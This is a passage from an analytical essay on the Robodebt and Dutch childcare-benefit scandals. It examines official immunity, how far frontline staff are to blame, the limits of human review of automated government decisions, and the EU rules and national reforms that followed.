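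The prosecutors wrote that they could not have prosecuted even if they had suspected a crime. The Dutch state is immune from criminal prosecution, and officials share its immunity if they were carrying out their assigned task, believed they were serving the public interest and did not act for their own gain. In the prosecutors' view, politicians should answer for the state's conduct, and the criminal courts should not judge it. They said the same would apply to any new facts that emerged.

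Parents complained to the appeal court in The Hague, which ruled on 13 July 2022. The finance ministry's two state secretaries, van Rij and de Vries (2022), told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* that the judges had gone further than the prosecutors on one point. The judges found a reasonable suspicion that the tax administration had discriminated from November 2013 to 2019, while it used a database of fraud signals. But immunity prevented a prosecution, and anything before 2016 was also too old to prosecute.

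According to Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, the court held that the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It still upheld the officials' immunity, because the political climate had favoured fighting fraud and the administrative courts had long backed the strict approach. It also decided that labelling parents as malicious or grossly negligent was not criminal coercion, since parents could appeal when officials refused them a personal repayment plan. But many of those parents did not know the grounds they would have had to contest.

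According to the Tweede Kamer, MPs asked whether it was fair that police officers had faced prosecution for the wrongful use of force while tax officials were immune. The comparison is awkward for the government because police officers on patrol also carry out a public task and usually believe they are serving the public.

The theory that politicians answer for the state also has a gap, because an official could have told a minister too little and neither would have had to answer in court for what followed. Dutch ministers testified that officials had kept them poorly informed, and the officials were immune from prosecution because they had acted for the state. According to the Supreme Court's procurator-general Silvis, in *Aangifte tegen bewindspersonen in de Toeslagenaffaire*, only the government or the lower house can order a minister's prosecution.

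### People whom nobody investigated

In Australia, no inquiry has judged the individual conduct of compliance officers or their team leaders. Holmes did examine how the work affected employees and what they had reported. Several findings mention the pressure Malisa Golightly put on her staff, but she died before any of these inquiries began.

Less is known about individual officials' responsibility in the Dutch case than in Robodebt. The 2020 inquiry could not examine lower-ranking officials, the 2024 inquiry did not look into officials' intentions, and the prosecutors did not open the case files. In March 2021 the government listed thirteen examples of the tax administration breaking the law, and ministers later confirmed to the Tweede Kamer that seven of them concerned the benefits department. The government attributed these unlawful decisions to organisations rather than to the people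 who took or approved them.

This silence neither clears nor condemns frontline staff. De Brouwer contrasted senior people who failed with the frontline and junior staff who "properly raised their concerns but were not listened to". That is fair to Colleen Taylor, but it leaves open how to judge a colleague who saw the same false debts and said nothing.

### The argument over frontline blame

The Australian findings suggest a case against frontline staff. The code of conduct binds every public servant, and the taskforce held that an employee's sincere belief that she was acting properly is no defence. It also counted staying silent about a reasonable concern as a breach. The anti-corruption commission added that Australian law has no general defence of superior orders, quoting a judge's remark that both soldiers and civilians have "a duty to disobey unlawful orders". A compliance officer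 who knowingly raised a false debt seems to fail all these tests.

Blaming Campbell does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. If two people commit a theft together, each is guilty of the whole theft, and the one who planned it is guilty of more.

Defenders of frontline staff reply that the staff lacked power and legal knowledge. An officer could not resume the requests to employers or change the rule on averaging, and if she refused a file, her manager could give it to someone else. Taylor took her objection to the head of DHS, but the department did not change the method. Jeannie-Marie Blake also claims that objecting led to reprisals, though this is untested.

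Compliance officers' limited legal knowledge is also a strong argument against blaming them. The managers who designed Robodebt misunderstood the Social Security Act, although they could have asked DHS's lawyers. The anti-corruption commission excused Morrison because he had to rely on his department. A compliance officer was far less able to check the law than a cabinet minister, so it would be strange to expect more of her. The public service's guide to handling misconduct also distinguishes wilful misbehaviour from honest mistakes and lack of capability. Managers can generally deal with mistakes and lack of capability through measures such as training.

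But staff did not need to know the law to see that a particular person owed nothing. If a woman's file says she left her job in November, the officer can tell that she did not earn wages there the following March. The objection that somebody else would have raised the debt is weaker still. Refusing may have achieved little, but that does not make the officer's decision right.

Blame should therefore depend on what an official could tell about the case, what she could change, and what she risked by trying. By that standard, an Australian officer who averaged the income of someone who never replied deserves little blame for that one debt. She deserves more if she noticed that such debts kept turning out to be wrong and never mentioned it. The officer in Ms H's case is harder to excuse, because he decided that Ms H had worked all year although Centrelink had already confirmed when she left her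 job. If he was ordered to ignore old evidence, whoever gave the order deserves more blame than he does.

A Dutch official who reclaimed a full year's benefit in 2014 had the support of the country's highest administrative court and hardly any choice. But an official who labelled a parent grossly negligent without recording a reason was legally required to make a judgement about that parent, and no court had told him what to conclude. If he knew that he had no evidence, he is more blameworthy than most of the Australian officers who averaged incomes. If a manager had told him to apply the label to every debt above €3,000, the manager bears most of the blame.

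## Whether stronger human review would have prevented the harm

Robodebt compliance officers averaged incomes by hand for a year before the software did, and Dutch officials took part in most of the decisions that put parents into debt. Requiring a person to take part in each decision would therefore not necessarily have prevented the harm. Whether more review would have helped depends on what the reviewers could find out and what they were allowed to change.

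### Evidence for and against

The best argument for human review is DHS's record before July 2015, when officers still sought actual pay records. The woman in the earlier example would have owed nothing if an officer had asked her employer what date she left. Under the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), nobody opened her file unless she replied.

The manual phase and the years after 2016 both count against this argument. In early 2017 DHS put officers back into more cases. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the OCI before 2017, 681,292 under Employment Income Confirmation and 247,459 under Check and Update Past Income. About 81 per cent of these reviews took place under the versions with more staff involvement. The figures do not show how many debts were false, and people who replied probably got fairer results than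 under the OCI. But DHS still averaged the incomes of people who did not reply, and compliance officers could not change that policy.

Before Robodebt, officers succeeded because they could demand pay records. A computer given each fortnight's wages would have cleared a recipient who owed nothing without anyone reviewing her file, but even a very careful officer could not have cleared her from an annual total. In the Netherlands, the main defect was the all-or-nothing approach to repayment, which proportionate repayment could fix without extra reviewers.

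### Research on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues against relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge, and let agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then submit its reasons to democratic review.

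Both scandals support the argument that human review can give false reassurance. In the Netherlands, Peter Veld accepted tougher group checks on condition that parents could get errors corrected, and he might have refused if he had known how rarely they could. In Australia, the minister had the Department of Human Services add a manual step to the Online Compliance Intervention in early 2017, but income averaging continued.

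His point about people's inability to spot errors fits Robodebt less well. Taylor, Blake and Simpson all noticed that the method was wrong, but they needed permission to act.

Green's remedy would probably have worked better in Australia than in the Netherlands. If it had required DHS to publish evidence that averaging was reliable, DHS would have had to explain its own unfavourable 2014 comparison. Dutch parents suffered mainly from a legal rule that the highest administrative court had approved. In 2013, when politicians and newspapers were demanding action on fraud, a democratic review might well have approved the rule too.

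Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) asked Dutch public bodies how they oversee the software they use to choose which files to check (*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*). They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, received 36 complete answers and held group interviews with eleven. Many of the bodies interviewed said the selection had no effect on the later assessment, because an official handles a selected file like any other.

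That may be true, but Drouen and colleagues did not observe the officials at work. An official who knows that a file was selected because it looked risky may read it more suspiciously without realising it. Their respondents were also involved in developing, introducing and using these tools, so they had some reason to think well of them.

### Five conditions for an effective check

An official may let a wrong decision stand because she cannot see that it is wrong, has no time to find out, is not allowed to change it, or would suffer for changing it. She may also correct one file while thousands with the same error go through. A check that changes outcomes therefore has to meet five conditions:

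1. **Evidence:** the official sees information that could prove the decision wrong.
2. **Time:** she has long enough to read it and ask questions.
3. **Discretion:** she may depart from the standard result.
4. **Safety:** clearing a case does not harm her standing or her job.
5. **Escalation:** she can report a pattern of errors to someone who does not run the scheme and who has to decide whether she is right.

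We can test them on two files. The first is from Robodebt, where Ms H's debt was calculated as if she had worked all year for an employer she had left in November. The second is a composite Dutch file about a parent in the CAF 11 group whose contract lacked one signature.

| Condition | Ms H | Parent in CAF 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Her record contained the date she left, but officers may have had orders not to consult such evidence | The official had her papers, but the order to stop payments gave poor reasons or none |
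| Time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Discretion | Staff could reduce a debt to nil on reassessment | The official could accept her explanation, but could not reduce the sum if he rejected it |
| Safety | Doubtful, since at least one office had ranked officers by debts raised in 2015 | Doubtful, since staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud |
| Escalation | Weak, since the manager who answered Taylor was responsible for the scheme | Weak, since the department's legal adviser was not independent |

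Letting staff use the evidence on file might have saved Ms H from the debt collector. It would not have helped the CAF 11 parent, because more evidence could only have confirmed that the signature was missing. She needed an official willing to let her sign late, or a rule that made the repayment proportionate to the mistake.

Escalation matters most to people whose files nobody has opened. An officer who finds payslips for ten people can clear those ten people's debts. If she also reports that the debts were all wrong for the same reason, and someone with authority acts on it, she can help people who never answered the letter. Taylor reported one such shared fault, the use of averaging.

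### What a quota does to a review

In an invented example, an officer works 450 minutes a day and spends 60 of them on breaks and meetings. Her daily quota is 26 files, so she has an average of 15 minutes for each. She needs 9 minutes to accept an averaged figure and 45 minutes to check a file fully by telephoning the recipient and comparing payslips.

If she checks four files fully and accepts the other 22, she needs

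4 × 45 + 22 × 9 = 378 minutes,

which just fits into her 390. A fifth full check would take her over the limit. If five of the 26 debts are false and she cannot tell in advance which, her four full checks will find on average 4 × 5 ÷ 26, or about 0.8, of them a day. She accepts the other four or so, and her name is on those decisions.

Hiring a second officer with the same quota would double the number of files handled but not change the proportion checked. Halving the quota to 13 would allow the officer seven full checks a day, and she could check every file only if she took no more than eight. A minister who promises that a person will look at each case should therefore say how many cases that person will have.

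A large benefit system rarely has enough staff to check everyone in full. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits department, paid more than 8.1 million benefits in 2025, according to its annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025*. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 4 million hours, or the full-time work of 2,700 officials at 1,500 hours a year each. Someone or something therefore has to choose which files officials read, and the fairness of the review depends partly on that choice.

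### European rules on human intervention

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A government may use them if a law permits it and suitable safeguards are in place. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that automatically calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a person then relies mainly on that score to make the final decision.

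The Dutch data protection regulator then had to explain what this meant for software that selects files. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on 10 October that an agency needs no special law for such software if a meaningful human assessment follows and the agency has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand. In 2025 it restated its requirements in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, addressed to the tax administration. Selection must not automatically have other serious consequences, people must be able to know about it, and the agency must check for discrimination periodically.

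The old risk model for childcare benefit might have failed this test even when the official did the job well, because a high score alone could delay a parent's payment.

In July 2025 the regulator added guidance on how to organise human intervention. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a government notice, says its purpose is to promote careful decisions and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination.

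The Dutch tax administration, which no longer includes the benefits department, told the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in 2025 that it was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and did not know about the rest. The regulator replied that the administration still had to establish whether the intervention was meaningful. The administration had tested only a very small number of the tools for bias. The regulator asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

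The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override it and know about automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

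Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act would have covered the worst parts of both scandals. Had Article 22 applied in Australia, it could have covered the OCI's debts against people who never replied, but Australian law expressly permitted automated decisions, so the dispute would have been about safeguards. Article 22 would not have covered officers who averaged incomes by hand. It also would not have covered the order to stop payments in CAF 11, because a manager made that decision, even if it was a bad one. The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt either, because dividing a salary by 26 is unlikely to count as artificial intelligence.

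### Dutch reforms

The most useful Dutch reforms changed the rules officials apply. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, sixteen years after the Council of State first recommended one. In their reply to the 2024 inquiry, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024), the ministries of social affairs and finance wrote that the benefits department can now reduce repayments, no longer uses the all-or-nothing approach and hears people before it decides. These changes allow officials to help a parent they believe.

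Officials also have to use that discretion. Dutch social security law already let agencies waive repayment for an "urgent reason", but the 2024 inquiry thought that agencies and courts used this exception too rarely. The inquiry recommended reviving the exception as a working hardship clause, according to *Overzicht aanbevelingen PEFD* (2026), a government list of its 19 recommendations and the cabinet's replies. A hardship clause does little for parents if an official must justify a waiver to three superiors but can reclaim the money without justifying it to anyone.

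The department suspended its intensive checks in 2019–20 because the safeguards were inadequate, and by late 2024 it was restarting them in stages. When it recognises organised abuse, it still stops the benefit and reclaims what it should not have paid. The Ministerie van SZW and the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged the risk of losing sight of people again in such cases. The CAF 11 parents needed an official to examine each family before payments stopped, but the ministries did not say in their reply whether this is now required.

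The inquiry also wanted an enforceable right to personal contact with government agencies. The interior minister declined to create one in the Ministerie van BZK's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (September 2025), but accepted a "moral" right. He argued that a legal right would need restrictions, such as a limit on how often a person could make contact each day or week, and that people might then argue about the right instead of the problem they had called about. He also noted that some officials would need training to handle emotional conversations.

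His worry about litigation is reasonable, but Robodebt shows how weak a moral right can be. DHS could leave the compliance division's number off its letters, and recipients could not insist on speaking to an officer. The minister himself reported that when officials contact people who have lodged an objection, disputes end sooner and people accept unfavourable decisions more readily. Since January 2024, Dutch agencies have had a general duty to provide appropriate support, and the cabinet planned a bill to make contact compulsory at certain points. In June 2026, Heerma told parliament in *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde* that the government would revise important parts of this bill and introduce it in stages.

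A separate bill on enforcement in social security has made more progress. The House of Representatives passed it on 2 July 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Opvolging aangenomen moties wetsbehandeling Handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026). Under the plans the cabinet described in 2024, claimants would get a reasonable time to correct a mistake without punishment, and agencies would decide whether a sanction was needed. The bill covers social security payments such as unemployment benefit, but not childcare benefit, which falls under other legislation. For childcare benefit, the cabinet has a more radical plan to pay childcare providers directly. Parents would have no advance to repay, and no official would have to judge their paperwork for that purpose.

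In January 2025 the social affairs minister promised parliament an annual progress report on the inquiry's recommendations. By May 2026 the government had not sent one, according to internal notes published as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD* (2026). Officials at the social affairs ministry argued that a July 2025 letter about another commission's report could count as the progress report, although the letter did not say so. A parliamentary committee asked for the report three times.

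In *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, Palmen-Schlangen (2026) blamed the delay on the fall of the previous cabinet and the transfer of responsibility to her. Writing on 8 July, she promised a full account before the autumn recess and attached a list that repeated the cabinet's replies of December 2024.

### Australian reforms

Commissioner Holmes wanted a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with plain explanations, a clear path to review and published business rules. The government committed to such a framework in November 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on it a year later. From 10 December 2026, a related change to the Privacy Act will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use computer programs.

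Publishing the business rules in 2016 would have helped, because anyone could then have read that DHS divided annual income by 26 and worked out how this would affect a seasonal worker, without seeing any case files. Outside experts could have challenged the method for everyone at once, and employees would not have been the only people able to report it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that the government consider establishing a body to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. But a body that audited only automated decisions would have had no reason to look at the officers who averaged incomes by hand in 2015, or at the spreadsheet in Simpson's office. To judge whether a human check works, the body would also need to examine staff instructions, workloads and targets.

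The government promised that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services would invest in training and regularly ask frontline staff for feedback. Asking for feedback does not by itself give staff a way to escalate concerns, because nobody has to act on it.

Holmes's proposal that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs would help those who do not know how their policies affect people. A deputy secretary answering the compliance line in January 2017 would have heard from callers who had their payslips. But ignorance was only part of the problem. Harfield already knew that averaging was affecting too many people, and a week on the phones would not have changed the budget.

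The first stage of Australia's whistleblower reforms began on 1 July 2023, and the government promised a second. Most of the reprisals that Blake alleges date from earlier that year, so her case provides little evidence of how well the new rules work. Even a good whistleblower law would meet the safety condition only partly. It could help an employee who reports wrongdoing and loses her job, but it is poorly suited to helping one who clears too many files and comes last in the office ranking.

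### Whether objections now change decisions

The evidence so far is mainly about whether managers talk to staff. Daniel Casey and Maria Maley examined what the heads of 113 Australian agencies told their employees about Robodebt in the six months after Holmes reported. According to ANU's summary of the study, *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform*, 50 agencies with more than 45,000 staff said nothing. Only four departments directly addressed the habit of yielding too readily to ministers. Services Australia was among the better agencies and held open discussions with staff. Those discussions are encouraging, but they do not show that anyone has since stopped a bad practice because a compliance officer objected to it.

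Dutch agencies can now change a bill by warning that it will not work in practice. Heerma explained that the government was revising the administrative law bill partly because of feasibility assessments and advice, and wanted to take more account of what agencies could manage. However, the revision delayed a measure meant to help citizens reach those agencies. The warnings came from organisations and may not reflect what their case workers thought.

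The cabinet also told the 2024 inquiry that it had relaxed the guidelines on contact between officials and members of parliament, and that ministries had appointed contact persons. The inquiry had wanted officials to be able to initiate such contact themselves. Such contact could let a case worker bypass her managers, if she dares to make it.

One Dutch official who objected did later gain a say in the reforms. Sandra Palmen (Palmen-Schlangen) was the benefits department's technical coordinator, and in a March 2017 memo, which nobody mentioned to the state secretary of the time, she argued for compensating the CAF 11 parents. She became state secretary through politics more than seven years later, in December 2024, and now coordinates the response to the inquiry.

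An audit could show whether objections from ordinary staff have any effect. Each agency would keep a register of staff reports that a practice produces wrong decisions, recording who decided on each report, how long it took and what changed. An outside auditor could then sample the reports and ask the employees who made them whether the record is accurate. The auditor should also compare these employees' later appraisals, contract renewals and workloads with those of similar colleagues, and do the same for officials who clear an unusually high number of cases.

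The auditor could test the review itself by putting invented files into the normal queue. Half would contain a document that disproves the proposed debt, such as a letter confirming when a job ended. If officials reject the proposed debt in nearly all of those files and in few of the others, the review works. The auditor could also tell some officials that a risk model had chosen a file and others that it had been chosen at random. If both groups reach the same decisions, the Dutch agencies that say selection does not influence assessment are probably right. The benefits department already uses random checks, so neither explanation would seem odd to officials.

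The most informative figure would be the number of people whose debts were cancelled because an official found an error in someone else's file.
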